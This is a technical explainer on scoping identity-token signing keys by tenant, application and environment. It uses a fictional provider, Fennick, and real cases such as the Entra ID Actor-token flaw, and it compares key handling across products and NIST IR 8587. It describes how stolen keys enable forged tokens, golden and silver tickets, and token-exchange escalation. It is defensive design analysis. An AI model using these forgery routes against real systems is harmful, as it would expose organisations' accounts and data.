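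Azure AD Graph did not compare the token's tenant with the tenant the request was for. This comparison is part of step 7 of the check, whereas Exchange Online had skipped step 6 in 2023. The consequences were at least as serious. Mollema could have acted as any user in almost any organisation on Entra ID, including administrators with full control of the organisation's accounts. Stricter login policies would not have protected organisations, because those policies do not apply to Actor tokens.

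Mollema tested the flaw only in tenants he had access to, and reported it on 14 July 2025. Microsoft released a fix worldwide three days later. The flaw, CVE-2025-55241, has the maximum severity score of 10 in MITRE's public catalogue (MITRE, 2025). The score was 9.0 at first, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft patch of widespread Entra ID authentication flaw disclosed*.

Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's Security Response Center told The Stack, a technology news site, that the company had fixed the validation code and found no evidence of abuse. Customers can do little to confirm this, because Mollema knew of no customer with a log of requests that only read data through the interface. Gallagher also said that Microsoft was working to get all its applications to use standard libraries, much as the Board had recommended the year before.

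Separate keys for each tenant would have stopped Mollema only if Azure AD Graph had verified his token with the key of the tenant whose data he requested. The signature check would then have failed. If the service had used the key of the tenant that the token came from, the check would have passed, because the token was genuine.

Separate keys probably did keep the flaw from crossing between clouds. Microsoft's national clouds are separate deployments of its services that sign tokens with their own keys. Mollema considers it unlikely that a token from the public cloud would have worked in one of them, but he had no access to a national cloud and could not test this. He also suspects that the flaw let one tenant reach another within the same national cloud.

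## Separate keys for each tenant

Each of Microsoft's keys for organisations can sign tokens for every organisation in its public cloud. To limit a stolen key to one customer's data, a provider has to give each tenant its own key, and usually its own issuer too. Applications then have to accept only tokens from the issuer of the customer whose data they are accessing.

### One issuer per tenant

Suppose Fennick replaces its commercial issuer with one for the hospital and one for the bank, each with its own key set:

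```
Issuer                                          Keys in its key set
https://login.fennick.example/marsh-hospital    marsh-01
https://login.fennick.example/oriel-bank        oriel-01
```

The nurse's sign-in then takes five steps.

1. The nurse opens the hospital's web address for Files. Files looks up the address in its settings and finds the hospital's issuer.
2. Files sends the browser to that issuer's login page, where the identity provider searches only the hospital's accounts.
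3. After the nurse logs in, the identity provider selects the key of the tenant that owns the nurse's account.
4. It writes the hospital's issuer name in the `iss` claim and signs the token with `marsh-01`.
5. Files checks the token against the hospital's key set, which doesn't contain the bank's key.

A mistake in step 3 can undo the partition even if no key is stolen. If the identity provider takes the tenant's name from a field in the browser's request, a hospital employee can change the field to `oriel-bank` and receive a token signed with the bank's key. The identity provider has to take the tenant's name from the account record instead.

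Files also has to store the issuer's name with each account number, because OpenID Connect Core treats the two together as the only reliable identifier for a user.

The arrangement is simplest for an application with one customer. If the hospital builds its own shift-planning program and uses Fennick's login, its developers enter one issuer in the settings, and an ordinary library verifies the tokens. If Fennick suspects that someone has stolen `marsh-01`, it can withdraw that key, and only the hospital's staff have to log in again.

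### How six products assign keys

The table shows how six widely used login products assigned signing keys as of 2025. The last column covers only the tokens that someone with a stolen key could forge directly, where applications check tokens correctly.

| Product | What has its own issuer | Who shares a signing key | What the thief of one key can forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra ID | each organisation's tenant | all organisations in the same cloud | tokens for any user in any of those organisations |
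| Google Firebase Authentication | each developer's project | all projects | tokens for any user of any application that relies on Firebase logins |
| Amazon Cognito | each user pool (a directory of accounts) | nobody outside the pool | identity tokens or access tokens for any user in one pool, since each kind has its own key |
| Auth0 | each Auth0 tenant | nobody outside the tenant | tokens for any user and application in one tenant |
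| Okta | each authorization server, of which a customer can have several | nobody outside the server | tokens for any user, at the applications and APIs that trust one server |
| Keycloak | each realm (a separate set of users and applications) | nobody outside the realm | tokens for any user in one realm |

Separate issuers don't guarantee separate keys. Entra ID and Firebase name a different issuer for each customer, but the metadata of all those issuers leads to the same keys. A Firebase token names the developer's project in both the issuer and the audience, and Google tells developers to check both. These checks stop a user of one project from using a genuine token in another, but a forger with Google's signing key can write whichever project name the application expects.

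Customers can check for shared keys themselves, because key sets are public. If two tenants' key sets contain the same verification key, the tenants share a signing key. The check is worth repeating, because a provider can change its keys without changing any address. Even if the keys differ, the customer still has to find out whether applications reject tokens for one tenant that are signed with the other's key.

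Keycloak's `master` realm is an exception to the table's last row. Its administrators can manage every other realm on the same installation, so someone who steals the `master` realm's signing key may be able to gain access to them all.

The word "tenant" can also mislead a customer who asks a supplier about its keys. Suppose Fennick had bought Auth0's service instead of running its own identity provider. Fennick would then be the Auth0 tenant, and the hospital and the bank would normally be two groups of users inside it. Auth0's Organizations feature can put the group's name in the token, but one key still signs for both. Fennick could truthfully advertise that Auth0 gives every tenant its own key, but a thief with Fennick's key could forge tokens for all of its customers. To give each customer its own key, Fennick would need a separate Auth0 tenant for each one. The same applies to Cognito's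 user pools and Keycloak's realms.

### Applications that serve many tenants

Files serves both the hospital and the bank, so it has to accept both issuers without letting either one sign for the other's users. It needs a list that connects each customer to an issuer:

```
Web address                    Customer          Issuer
marsh.files.fennick.example    marsh-hospital    https://login.fennick.example/marsh-hospital
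oriel.files.fennick.example    oriel-bank        https://login.fennick.example/oriel-bank
```

The web address is the easiest starting point, because Files has it before any token arrives. An application with one web address for all tenants can ask for a work email address and look up its domain. A false email address does little harm at this stage, because it only sends the browser to a login page where the visitor has no account. But the application has to record which issuer it chose and accept a token only from that issuer.

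An API that all customers call at one address is harder to design. Programs often call it with a token they already hold, so only the token identifies the customer. The API then has to read the issuer's name from the token before verifying it. This is safe if the API uses the name only to find a row in its own list, and takes both the key set and the customer from that row.

A thief with the hospital's key then can't pass off a token as coming from the bank's issuer. But the thief can name the hospital's issuer and write `oriel-bank` in the tenant claim. The signature will be valid, and an API that goes by the tenant claim will open the bank's documents. The API must either open only the documents of the customer in the row, which is the hospital, or reject the token because the tenant claim names a different customer.

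Many business applications also let customers use their own identity providers. The hospital might have its staff log in through Entra ID and ask Files to accept those tokens. The list then contains issuers that Fennick doesn't run, which raises two problems. First, if the bank also uses Entra ID, its row has a different issuer, but Microsoft signs both customers' tokens with the same keys. Fennick can't give them separate keys by editing its list. Second, an attacker who can edit the bank's row can replace its issuer with their own and sign tokens for the bank without stealing a key.

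Keeping separate keys for each customer creates work, which tempts developers to pool them. Many token libraries expect one issuer and one key set when the application starts. An application with 5,000 customers would have to load 5,000 key sets, and refreshing them all every 24 hours would mean fetching one about every 17 seconds. It would also have to add new customers without restarting, and a failed fetch could lock out a customer. A developer can avoid most of this by copying all the keys into one list, but then any customer's key can sign tokens for any other customer.

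A safer application fetches an issuer's key set when it first receives a token from that issuer, and stores the set under the issuer's name. The name matters because key identifiers are unique only within one issuer's key set. Suppose Files stores keys by identifier alone, and the hospital runs its own identity provider. A hospital administrator could publish a key labeled `oriel-01`, the same identifier as the bank's key. If Files loaded the hospital's key after the bank's, it would overwrite the bank's key and accept bank tokens signed by the administrator.

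Some companies check each customer's token once, at a gateway that then issues a new token for the applications behind it. If the gateway signs all the new tokens with one shared global key, anyone who steals that key can reach every customer's data, even though the customers' original tokens are signed with separate keys.

### One key for a group of tenants

A provider can also divide its tenants into groups and give each group its own key. If 5,000 tenants share one key, stealing it exposes all of them. With ten keys, one theft exposes 500 tenants, and with fifty keys it exposes 100. Giving every tenant its own key would protect at most 99 more tenants per theft, so the first few divisions bring most of the benefit.

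When customers share a signing key, each customer's risk depends on who else uses it. If Fennick puts all its banks in one group, their key becomes an attractive target, but Fennick can guard it more closely than the others. If it spreads the banks among the groups, no single theft exposes them all, but almost any stolen key exposes at least one bank. A provider can also give each of its most sensitive customers a separate key and group the rest. Subsidiaries of the same company are sensible candidates for sharing a key because their staff often already have access to one another's data.

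Fennick could still give every tenant its own issuer and list the group's key in each tenant's key set. Applications would then reject tokens signed with that key for tenants outside the group, because those tenants' key sets don't contain it. Fennick could also move the bank to its own key later by changing the bank's key set, and applications that reload key sets regularly would need no new settings. The set would have to list both keys until the last token signed with the old one expired. During that time, tokens signed with the group's key could still give access to the bank's data.

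### NIST's rules on the scope of a key

NIST's guidance on protecting tokens, Interagency Report 8587 (Galluzzo and Regenscheid), allows a group of tenants to share a key, at least in its draft. Its examples of the "lowest reasonable level" for a key's scope include a set of customers.

The draft's ban on using a key outside its segment is easy to test with a forged token like the one in the earlier hospital and bank example. The rule on scope is more open to dispute because the draft does not define "reasonable" or limit the size of a set of customers. Microsoft could argue that all the organisations in its public cloud are one set. A customer could reply that Amazon, Auth0 and Okta already divide their keys more finely, so a lower level is reasonable.

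The draft requires federal bodies and their cloud providers to determine and document what each key may sign. If they expect to exchange identity information between separate security domains, they must also record these limits in a trust agreement. This gives an agency a reason to ask its provider who else shares its key. The draft is voluntary unless a government policy, contract or grant makes it binding, so an agency can make the rule mandatory by putting it in a contract.

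NIST published the draft on 22 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. Galluzzo and Regenscheid specifically asked for views on how difficult it is to limit a key's scope and how long keys should stay in use. NIST (2026) announced the final version on 15 September 2026. According to Mascellino, nearly 250 comments shaped it, and the contributors included Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and Okta. Okta also owns Auth0, so these four companies make five of the six products in the table above.

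According to Mascellino's summary, the final text tells providers to scope keys to the narrowest sensible boundary. It also prohibits using a key that is valid outside a federally authorised environment to sign tokens inside one. The draft explicitly mentions a "set of customers" and bans any use of a key outside its segment, but neither provision is confirmed for the final text. NIST wrote the report for federal systems, but Pogorelec quotes Galluzzo as recommending it to anyone who uses tokens to manage access, including private companies.

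### How long a key may stay in use

In the draft, the recommended maximum time before replacing a key depended mainly on how many tenants shared it. In the final text, according to Mascellino, it depends on the system's impact level, a federal rating of low, moderate or high for how much harm a security failure could cause.

| Where the key is used | Draft, December 2025 | Final, high-impact systems | Final, all other systems |
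|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service, key shared by several tenants | 30 days | 90 days | 1 year |
| Cloud service, separate key for each tenant | 3 months | 90 days | 1 year |
| An organisation's own premises | 1 year | 90 days | 1 year |

The final columns apply Mascellino's summary to the draft's three cases. The summary is short and may leave out exceptions in the full text.

For high-impact systems, the final version lets a provider keep a shared key three times as long as the draft allowed, and for other systems, twelve times as long. The limit became stricter only for high-impact systems on an organisation's own premises, where it fell from a year to 90 days.

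The draft's three-month category is also narrower than it first appears. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe a provider that gives each tenant its own key-management service, as well as its own keys that are not valid for anyone else. Their 30-day example is a platform whose tenants share key-management capabilities. If Fennick kept `marsh-01` and `oriel-01` in one signing service, it would probably have had to replace both every 30 days, because an attacker who took over that service might be able to use both.

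The draft let a provider keep a key longer if fewer tenants depended on it. We can measure this trade by multiplying the number of tenants that a stolen key exposes by the number of days it remains useful. A theft is equally likely on any day of a key's life, let's assume, and the key stops working when the period ends. On average, the thief then has half the period left:

```
shared key, 30 days:      15 days x number of tenants
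separate key, 90 days:    45 days x 1 tenant
```

With three tenants, a stolen shared key and a stolen separate key expose the same number of tenant-days. With 5,000 tenants, the shared key exposes 75,000 tenant-days and the separate key 45. To match the separate key, the provider would have to replace the shared one every 26 minutes. The difference is greater under the final periods, because a shared key can last as long as a separate one. Under the final text, a provider therefore no longer gets a longer period for narrowing a key's scope, and has to justify separate keys by the smaller loss from each theft.

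This calculation covers only a single theft, and a provider with 5,000 keys has more keys to protect. It also treats one tenant exposed for 5,000 days as equal to 5,000 tenants exposed for one day, which is rarely true. A thief can copy a mailbox or a folder of documents in hours. A short exposure period does little to prevent this, but a narrow scope limits what the thief can reach from the start.

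The hospital may see the trade-off differently from Fennick. With its own key, it is no longer exposed to thefts of other customers' keys. But under the draft's limits, a thief who stole the hospital's key could use it for up to three months instead of 30 days. A provider can avoid this by giving each tenant a separate key and still replacing it every month, though this means more replacements.

Short periods help most against old copies that nobody has noticed. Any of the periods in the table would have made the key that Storm-0558 used in 2023 useless years earlier, if Microsoft had also withdrawn the verification key when the period ended.

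The length of the period matters more when a key is stolen soon after it enters use. The group's known access lasted 40 days, from 15 May to 24 June. If Microsoft had put the key into use on 15 May and the group had stolen it and started using it that day, a 30-day limit would have ended the access on 14 June, the day before the State Department noticed the intrusion. A 90-day limit would not have shortened the access.

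The draft recommends that providers replace keys automatically, but products that separate keys well do not necessarily do this. *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* (Łaskawiec, 2026) compared Keycloak with the draft and noted that automatic replacement of realm keys was still a request in the project's backlog in January 2026. Without that feature, a company that runs a realm for each customer has to replace every realm's key by hand or write software to do it.

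## Separate keys for each application or audience

Fennick could also divide its keys by application, with `assistant-01` for Assistant, `files-01` for Files and `console-01` for Console. Every token already names its application in the audience claim, so an application can reject a token that was issued for another one. If each application also accepted only its own key, someone who stole one key couldn't use it to forge tokens for the other applications.

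The audience claim stops someone with a genuine token from using it at an application it wasn't issued for. If a Fennick engineer may use Assistant but not Console, Console rejects the engineer's token because the token's audience is `assistant`. The same check stops a dishonest application from using its users' tokens at another application. Microsoft calls accepting tokens meant for another resource an example of the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority on their behalf. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that an application also raise a security alert as soon as it receives a token with a missing or wrong audience.

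A forger can write `console` in the audience field, so Console can reject a forged token only by checking which key signed it. The table compares two versions of Console. The first shares a signing key with the other applications and checks the audience. The second ignores the audience but accepts only tokens signed with `console-01`.

| Token sent to Console | Shared key, audience checked | Own key, audience ignored |
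|---|---|---|
| the engineer's genuine token for Assistant | rejects | rejects |
| forged with the key that signs for Assistant, audience `console` | accepts | rejects |
| forged with the key that signs for Console, audience `console` | accepts | accepts |

Some administrators wanted separate keys because of the problem in the first row. sec.today's *You need multiple SAML IDP signing keys* (2020) reports that far too many applications accept SAML assertions meant for other applications. An employee with access only to a site for cat pictures could then log in to the payroll system. The employer can't fix other companies' software, but almost all of it rejects invalid signatures. A separate key for each application therefore blocks assertions meant for other applications, even where developers forgot the audience check.

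The same post says that multiple keys don't change the impact of a key theft, but Okta's *Security Risk for Org-Wide Certificate* says that a compromised certificate for one application affects only that application. They describe different kinds of theft. The post is about an attacker who takes over the login server, which usually holds all the keys. Internet2's *Handling the IdP Signing Key*, written for universities, explains that the server needs its signing key whenever it runs. Even if the key is encrypted, the password is generally in an unencrypted file so that the server can restart unattended. An attacker who gets that far can copy all the keys. Separate keys help when only one of them leaks, for example from an administrator's laptop.

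### A SAML certificate for each application

SAML suits this kind of partition because an administrator often gives each application its verification key by hand, inside a certificate. An application that has only its own certificate rejects assertions signed with any other application's key. In Entra ID, the setup takes four steps.

1. An administrator adds the application to the organisation's tenant, and Entra ID generates a signing key and a certificate for that application alone.
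2. The administrator downloads the certificate, which contains only the verification key, and uploads it to the application.
3. When someone logs in, Entra ID signs the assertion with that application's key.
4. The application checks the signature against the uploaded certificate.

According to Microsoft's *Tutorial* on managing these certificates, each one is valid for three years by default. That is three times the longest period the draft NIST guidance recommends for any signing key. An application that doesn't check the expiry date will keep accepting an expired certificate, so a stolen key can stay useful even longer.

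Okta switched to this arrangement in May 2022. Before that, one certificate covered all of a customer's SAML applications by default. Older applications can still use that certificate, and Okta warns their administrators but doesn't force them to change. To switch, the administrator generates a new certificate in Okta, installs it in the application and activates it. The administrator should also delete the old certificate from the application, because an application that keeps both will still accept assertions forged with the old organisation-wide key.

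Okta still offers the organisation-wide certificate and acknowledges that it is simpler to manage. Some applications also require customers to share a key. Okta's *Share application key credentials for IdPs across Apps* gives the example of a company that needs two Okta entries for its finance application, which accepts only one SAML identity provider. Assertions from both entries must appear to come from the same provider, so the administrator copies the first entry's key to the second, which puts both entries in one partition.

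Other products make separate keys harder. In 2020, sec.today found that five of the 14 products it listed, including Auth0 and Microsoft's Active Directory Federation Services, could not give each application its own key. Shibboleth, a login system common at universities, supports separate keys but strongly recommends a single key pair for each function, such as signing. One practical reason is that a university often belongs to a federation, a group of institutions that accept one another's logins. Shibboleth's *Multiple Credentials* notes that the federation often controls the metadata where members' keys appear, so a university may not be able to show each application a different key.

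Sharing a key also makes it harder to replace. Auth0's *SAML integrations not working after signing key rotation* explains that an Auth0 tenant signs its JSON Web Tokens and SAML assertions with the same key pair. When a customer replaces the key, SAML logins to outside applications fail until each partner installs the new certificate, so the customer has to schedule the change with all of them. With a key for each application, the customer could schedule it with one partner at a time.

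### Application keys in Entra ID and Vault

This partition is harder to build because OpenID Connect applications normally fetch their keys from the issuer's key set. If Fennick puts `assistant-01`, `files-01` and `console-01` in the commercial issuer's key set, an ordinary library in Files will accept all three keys, because they all belong to the right issuer. Fennick has to either give each application its own key set or tell it which key identifiers to accept.

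Entra ID offers separate key sets, though for a different purpose. By default, an application's tokens carry a signature from what Microsoft's *Customize claims issued in the JSON web token (JWT) for enterprise applications* calls the "Azure global sign-in key". An organisation can also change what goes into the claims, and this creates a risk for applications that serve many organisations. A malicious administrator in one of them could put someone else's email address in a token, and Entra ID would sign it. Microsoft therefore requires an application to show that it expects customised tokens, and one way to do this is to use its own key:

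1. An administrator creates a certificate and exports the private key to a password-protected file.
2. The administrator sends the private key, its password and the matching verification key to Microsoft's management interface, which attaches them to the application's record in the tenant.
3. Entra ID signs the application's customised tokens with that key.
4. The application fetches its keys from an address that ends in `?appid=` and its own ID.

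An application that skips step 4 will look in the ordinary key set, fail to find the key and reject the tokens. This protects applications that never agreed to customised claims, but causes trouble for those that did. In *JWT ID token using different jwks uri which has appid parameter*, Kiran (2024) describes this problem with AWS AppSync, an Amazon service that checks tokens using only the issuer's address, and asks for a way to go back to the standard keys. A developer might instead accept both key sets, but then a thief with the global key could again forge tokens for the application.

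The application's key may also be easier to steal than the global one. Microsoft's sample script creates it on the administrator's computer, saves it to a temporary folder and doesn't delete the file. Organisations whose application serves only their own tenant can avoid handling a key by changing the `acceptMappedClaims` setting, but the global key then still signs the application's tokens. Microsoft warns against doing this for applications that serve several tenants.

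Vault, a program from the company HashiCorp that stores secrets and issues credentials, approaches the problem from the signing side. An administrator creates a named key and lists the clients whose tokens it may sign:

```
name                  files-key
algorithm             RS256
rotation_period       24h
allowed_client_ids    files
```

According to HashiCorp, an empty list means no client may use the key, and an asterisk means every client may. The empty list is a safe default because a forgotten setting produces an error instead of a key that signs for every client.

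However, the list controls only what Vault signs. It prevents a program that is allowed to request tokens for Assistant from getting them signed with `files-key`. Someone who has copied `files-key` can sign tokens without Vault, so Assistant still has to reject tokens signed with that key.

### Service keys and the domain key in Kerberos

Kerberos, a login protocol that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed in the 1980s, has given each service its own key from the start. Windows networks still use it. A central server called the key distribution centre shares a secret key with each service and has another key that it shares with no service. If Marsh Hospital runs such a network, the nurse's login works like this:

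1. The centre checks the nurse's password and returns a ticket-granting ticket, encrypted with the centre's own key.
2. When the nurse opens a shared folder, the nurse's computer sends this ticket back and asks for a ticket to the file server.
3. The centre decrypts the first ticket, reads the nurse's name and issues a second ticket, encrypted with the file server's key.
4. The file server decrypts the second ticket with its own key and opens the folder, usually without contacting the centre.

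A thief who has the file server's key can forge the second ticket for any user, including an administrator. Security specialists call the forged ticket a silver ticket. The hospital's payroll server has a different key and can't decrypt it, so it works only on the file server.

A thief who has the centre's own key can instead forge the first ticket, a forgery known as a golden ticket. The thief sends it to the centre in step 2, and the centre issues a genuine ticket for any service in the domain, the group of computers and accounts it manages. Separate service keys therefore don't contain the theft of the central key, because the thief doesn't need them.

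Even services that appear to have separate keys can share one. On Windows, the key belongs to the account that a service runs under, and several services on one machine often run under the machine's own account. Anyone who steals that account's key can forge tickets for all of them.

### A shared secret for each application

Each Kerberos service can forge tickets to itself, because the key that decrypts a ticket can also create one. An application that shares a signing secret with the identity provider can likewise forge tokens to itself. Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally advise against sharing secrets this way, even though a separate secret for each application limits the damage from a theft.

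The arrangement has an advantage they don't mention. If Files has only the secret it shares with Fennick's identity provider, it can't mistakenly verify a token with another application's key. With public verification keys, Files can load a whole key set and fail to check which key is meant for its tokens.

The main disadvantage is that Files now holds a key that can be used to forge tokens. An attacker who can read its settings, but not change its software or open its documents, can use this key to log in to Files as anyone. If Files held only a verification key, an attacker who read it could not forge tokens with it. In OpenID Connect, the forging key is the client secret, which the application also uses as its password with the identity provider. Developers have left such passwords in source code.

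Anyone who controls Files could misuse the secret too, but they can already open every document Files stores, so forging tokens for Files would gain them little. The danger is greater if Fennick gives Files and Console the same secret, because they could then forge an administrator's token for Console. The secret also makes disputes harder to settle. If a token in the logs shows the hospital's finance director deleting a folder, the signature can't prove whether the identity provider or Files created it.

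Fennick runs four applications in each of three environments, so it would need 12 shared secrets, each stored in two places. Replacing a secret means changing both copies at nearly the same time, whereas an application can fetch a new public verification key by itself. The draft NIST guidance also requires hardware protection for token-signing keys in systems with a moderate or high impact level. A shared secret is a signing key wherever it is stored, so a strict reading would require that protection in each application too. Using a separate key pair for each application divides the applications just as finely, and each signing key needs protection in only one place.

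### Token exchange between three applications

Applications often need to call one another, and this gives a forger a way around the partition. Say the nurse asks Assistant to summarise a letter stored in Files. Assistant has the nurse's token, but its audience is `assistant`, so Files would reject it. Token exchange, which RFC 8693 standardises, solves the problem. Assistant sends a request to Fennick's identity provider:

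```
grant_type       urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token    (the nurse's token for Assistant)
audience         files
```

The identity provider checks the nurse's token against the verification key for `assistant-01`. It then writes a new token with the nurse's account number and the audience `files`, signs it with `files-01` and returns it. Assistant uses the new token to fetch the letter.

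A thief who has copied `assistant-01` can forge a token for the bank's treasurer and have it exchanged in the same way. The identity provider will return a genuine token for Files, signed with a key that the thief never had. This token will pass every step of Files' token check and give the thief access to the treasurer's documents. The hackers who broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023 similarly traded a forged token for genuine access tokens.

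The table assumes that Fennick allows only one exchange, from Assistant to Files. It also includes the route through Console described earlier, where a thief creates an account with a known password and logs in.

| Stolen key | Applications that accept the forged tokens | Applications the thief can reach in the end |
|---|---|---|
| one key shared by all three | Assistant, Files, Console | Assistant, Files, Console |
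| `files-01` | Files | Files |
| `assistant-01` | Assistant | Assistant, Files |
| `console-01` | Console | Console, Assistant, Files |

Each separate key would open one application if these routes didn't exist. Because of them, a stolen key opens two on average, and stealing `console-01` is as bad as stealing the shared key.

Fennick can restrict the route from Assistant to Files by requiring Assistant to authenticate with its own credential before each exchange. A thief with only the signing key could then no longer send the exchange request directly. But the thief could still log in to Assistant with the forged token and ask for a summary of the treasurer's documents, and Assistant would make the exchange on the thief's behalf.

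Limiting what the new token can do helps in both cases. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft requires token services to restrict each token to the minimum the task needs. If Assistant can only get a token that lets it read one document for a few minutes, the thief can't use it to delete folders or change who can access them. The thief could still request one document after another, so Fennick would also need to limit the number of requests.

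The identity provider can prevent forged tokens from being exchanged by storing a digest of every token it issues and refusing to exchange any token whose digest isn't on the list. Checking only the token's identifier wouldn't be enough, because a thief could copy one from a genuine token. Each exchange would require a lookup in a list that every copy of the identity provider has to share, so Fennick would lose some of the convenience of stateless tokens, but only for exchanges. Assistant itself would still accept a forged token.

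### Applications that issue tokens of their own

An application may also be an identity provider. Okta's customers can give Office 365 its own signing certificate, like any other application in the Okta console. But Okta tells administrators to register the certificate with Microsoft before activating it, because the tokens go to Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider. Entra ID accepts them and issues its own tokens for email, documents and any other application the organisation has connected to it, so a thief with the Office 365 signing key may be able to reach all of them.

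According to Microsoft, the certificate that Active Directory Federation Services uses to sign tokens for Entra ID must match the one configured in Entra ID. Someone who steals the corresponding key can impersonate the organisation's users to Entra ID, which then issues genuine tokens that give the thief access to the other applications.

Programs can also cross the boundary, using Entra ID's federated identity credentials, which *Microsoft identity platform OIDC extensibility reference* (2026) describes as a way to trust tokens from external issuers such as GitHub. A program running on GitHub can exchange its GitHub token for one from Entra ID, without a stored password. This avoids the risk of a leaked password, but the security of the organisation's data now also depends on GitHub's signing key. Anyone who stole that key could forge a token for any GitHub program the organisation trusts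 and gain whatever access Entra ID gives that program.

An administrator who divides keys by application should find out which applications issue tokens or exchange them for other tokens. The keys for these applications need the strongest protection, and giving each downstream application a separate key doesn't reduce what a thief can reach after stealing one of them.

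## Separate keys for each environment, region and class of customer

Fennick's engineers guard the hospital's and the bank's keys in the same way because both belong to the commercial service, but they protect Fennick's three environments differently. In the government cloud, the signing key sits in a hardware security module, and two people must approve every change. The test system holds only made-up data, so every developer can log in to its servers. If all three environments keep a copy of the same key, a thief will try to steal it from the test system.

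Suppose the chance that someone steals a key in a given year is 5% in the test system, 1% in the commercial environment and 0.1% in the government cloud, and that the thefts are independent. The Harbour Agency, Fennick's government customer, then faces these risks:

```
one key, kept in all three places:   1 - (0.95 x 0.99 x 0.999) = 6.0% a year
separate key for the government:     0.1% a year
```

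Sharing the key makes a forged agency token about 60 times as likely. The percentages behind that figure are invented, but whatever the true ones are, a shared key is at least as easy to steal as it is from the least secure system that holds it.

Splitting keys by tenant reduces what a thief gains from stealing one key, but doesn't make any tenant's key harder to steal. Splitting by environment also makes it harder to steal a key that works in the best-guarded environment.

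Letting the test copy of Files accept the commercial key is less dangerous than letting the commercial copy accept the test key, because the test key still gives no access to real data. But test servers may then receive genuine commercial tokens, which an attacker can copy there and use in the commercial environment until they expire.

### Where providers draw the line

Test systems are usually the weaker side of a boundary. In an update based on its November 2025 security report, Microsoft says it retired another 560,000 unused and aged tenants and created a separate group of tenants, with strict access controls, for testing, development and demonstrations.

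Signing keys are only one connection between environments. A password stored on a test server may also work in production, and an attacker who finds it can log in without forging a token. Microsoft says it raised the share of secrets isolated across such boundaries from about 94% in April to about 98%. The percentage doesn't show what the remaining secrets give access to, and an attacker may need only one of them.

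Consumer and enterprise systems also need separate keys. Anyone can open a consumer account, and a provider may run the two systems on different software with different rules. Microsoft ran them this way when its mail service for organisations accepted a stolen consumer key. It has since made finer partitioning of signing keys an objective. Microsoft says in an update that it has done this for "many key types" but doesn't list them, so customers can't tell from the update whether organisations still share a key. Microsoft also reports that its standard library now validates more than 94% of the Entra ID tokens used inside the company. Custom code that handles the rest could still omit the check that ties a key to its issuer.

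Galluzzo and Regenscheid give the example of a cloud provider that may protect the signing keys for its commercial cloud differently from those for its government cloud. A commercial key should therefore not be valid in a tenant approved under FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal use. Otherwise, someone who stole the commercial key could forge tokens for a government agency without getting past the government cloud's defences.

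The draft also allows weaker protection for signing keys in lower-impact federal systems. High-impact systems must keep their keys in a hardware security module. Moderate-impact systems may use less isolated hardware, such as a secure processor inside an ordinary server, and low-impact systems may rely on software alone. If a provider used one key for both a low-impact and a high-impact system, it would have to protect every copy to the higher standard.

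Regions can also form a boundary, though often a weaker one. *Partitions*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains that AWS sorts its regions into groups, including commercial regions, regions in China and a US government cloud. The documentation of Prowler, a security scanner, also lists a European Sovereign Cloud. Each group has its own identity system, and credentials from one don't work in another. This separation is less convenient for customers, because features such as copying stored files between regions work only within a group.

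Regions within a group are less separate. According to AWS, all commercial regions depend on one control system in Northern Virginia for changes to accounts and permissions. That system sends each region a read-only copy of the settings, which the region uses to check its own requests. An attacker who took over the control system could therefore change permissions in every commercial region.

### Trust domains in SPIFFE

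Programs that call one another need identities too. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard that puts the environment into each program's name. Fennick could name its two copies of Files like this:

```
spiffe://test.fennick.example/files
spiffe://production.fennick.example/files
```

The trust domain is the part between `spiffe://` and the last slash. It is a set of names with its own issuing authority and keys. SPIFFE's introduction to its concepts recommends separate trust domains for different data centres or cloud regions, and for environments with different security practices, such as production and staging (a rehearsal copy of production).

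A program proves its name with a certificate or a JSON Web Token signed by its trust domain. If the production copy of Files calls the program that stores backups, the backup program checks the call in four steps:

1. It reads the trust domain in the caller's name.
2. It finds that domain's key set, which SPIFFE calls a bundle, among the ones it already has.
3. It verifies the signature with a key from that bundle only.
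4. It decides whether this caller may use the backups.

Someone who steals the test key can write the production name in a token, but in step 2 the verifier then looks up the production bundle, which doesn't contain the test key.

SPIFFE's standard for trust domains permits two domains to share a key but strongly advises against it. If they do, software that trusts the key without checking the domain will verify callers from both. Only the rules in step 4 can then keep test programs out, and the developer who writes them may assume that the earlier steps have already done so. A similar misunderstanding left a gap between Microsoft's token library and its mail service.

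The standard also affects how quickly a domain can withdraw a stolen key. A bundle can include a suggested interval for others to fetch it again. If it doesn't, the standard recommends a short interval, such as five minutes. However, the standard's example uses 28 days, so anyone who follows it could accept a stolen key for four weeks after its owner withdrew it.

### A separate issuer for each Kubernetes cluster

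Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across a group of servers called a cluster. Each cluster can act as an identity provider for its own programs. It signs tokens for service accounts, which are accounts for programs rather than people, and can publish a key set so outside services can check those tokens.

If Fennick runs Files in a production cluster, its token might contain these claims:

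```
iss    https://clusters.fennick.example/production
sub    system:serviceaccount:documents:files
```

The subject gives a section of the cluster (`documents`) and an account within it (`files`), but not the cluster itself. If Fennick installs the same software in a test cluster, tokens from that cluster will have the same subject. A storage service can tell the two clusters' tokens apart only by the issuer and its key.

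Fennick therefore has to write the storage service's rule to check both the issuer and the subject. A rule that checks only the subject would let the test copy open production documents as soon as the storage service trusted both issuers. Fennick also must not copy an old cluster's signing key and issuer name to a new cluster, because outside services would then treat the two clusters as one.

Replacing a cluster takes more work when each cluster has its own issuer. Fennick has to add the new issuer to every outside service that its programs use, and remove the old one afterwards. It could avoid this by reusing the old key and name, but anyone who had copied the key from the old cluster could then forge tokens for the new one.

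### What federation reopens

Separate environments sometimes have to communicate. Suppose a program in Fennick's test system uploads its results to a dashboard in production. To verify the program, production fetches the test domain's bundle. SPIFFE calls this federation. It works in one direction, so the test system can't verify production programs unless it fetches the production bundle too.

Once production has the test bundle, a thief with the test key can forge the identity of any test program and production will recognise it. The thief still can't pose as a production program. How much damage the thief can do depends on what production lets test programs do:

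| Production's rule | What a thief with the test key can do |
|---|---|
| only `spiffe://test.fennick.example/uploader` may upload results | upload false results |
| any program in the test domain may read the dashboard | read the dashboard |
| any program with a verified identity may open Files | open Files |

The thief can choose any name in the test domain and so gets every permission that production gives any test program. Fennick can limit the damage by naming individual programs in its rules and giving each only the access it needs.

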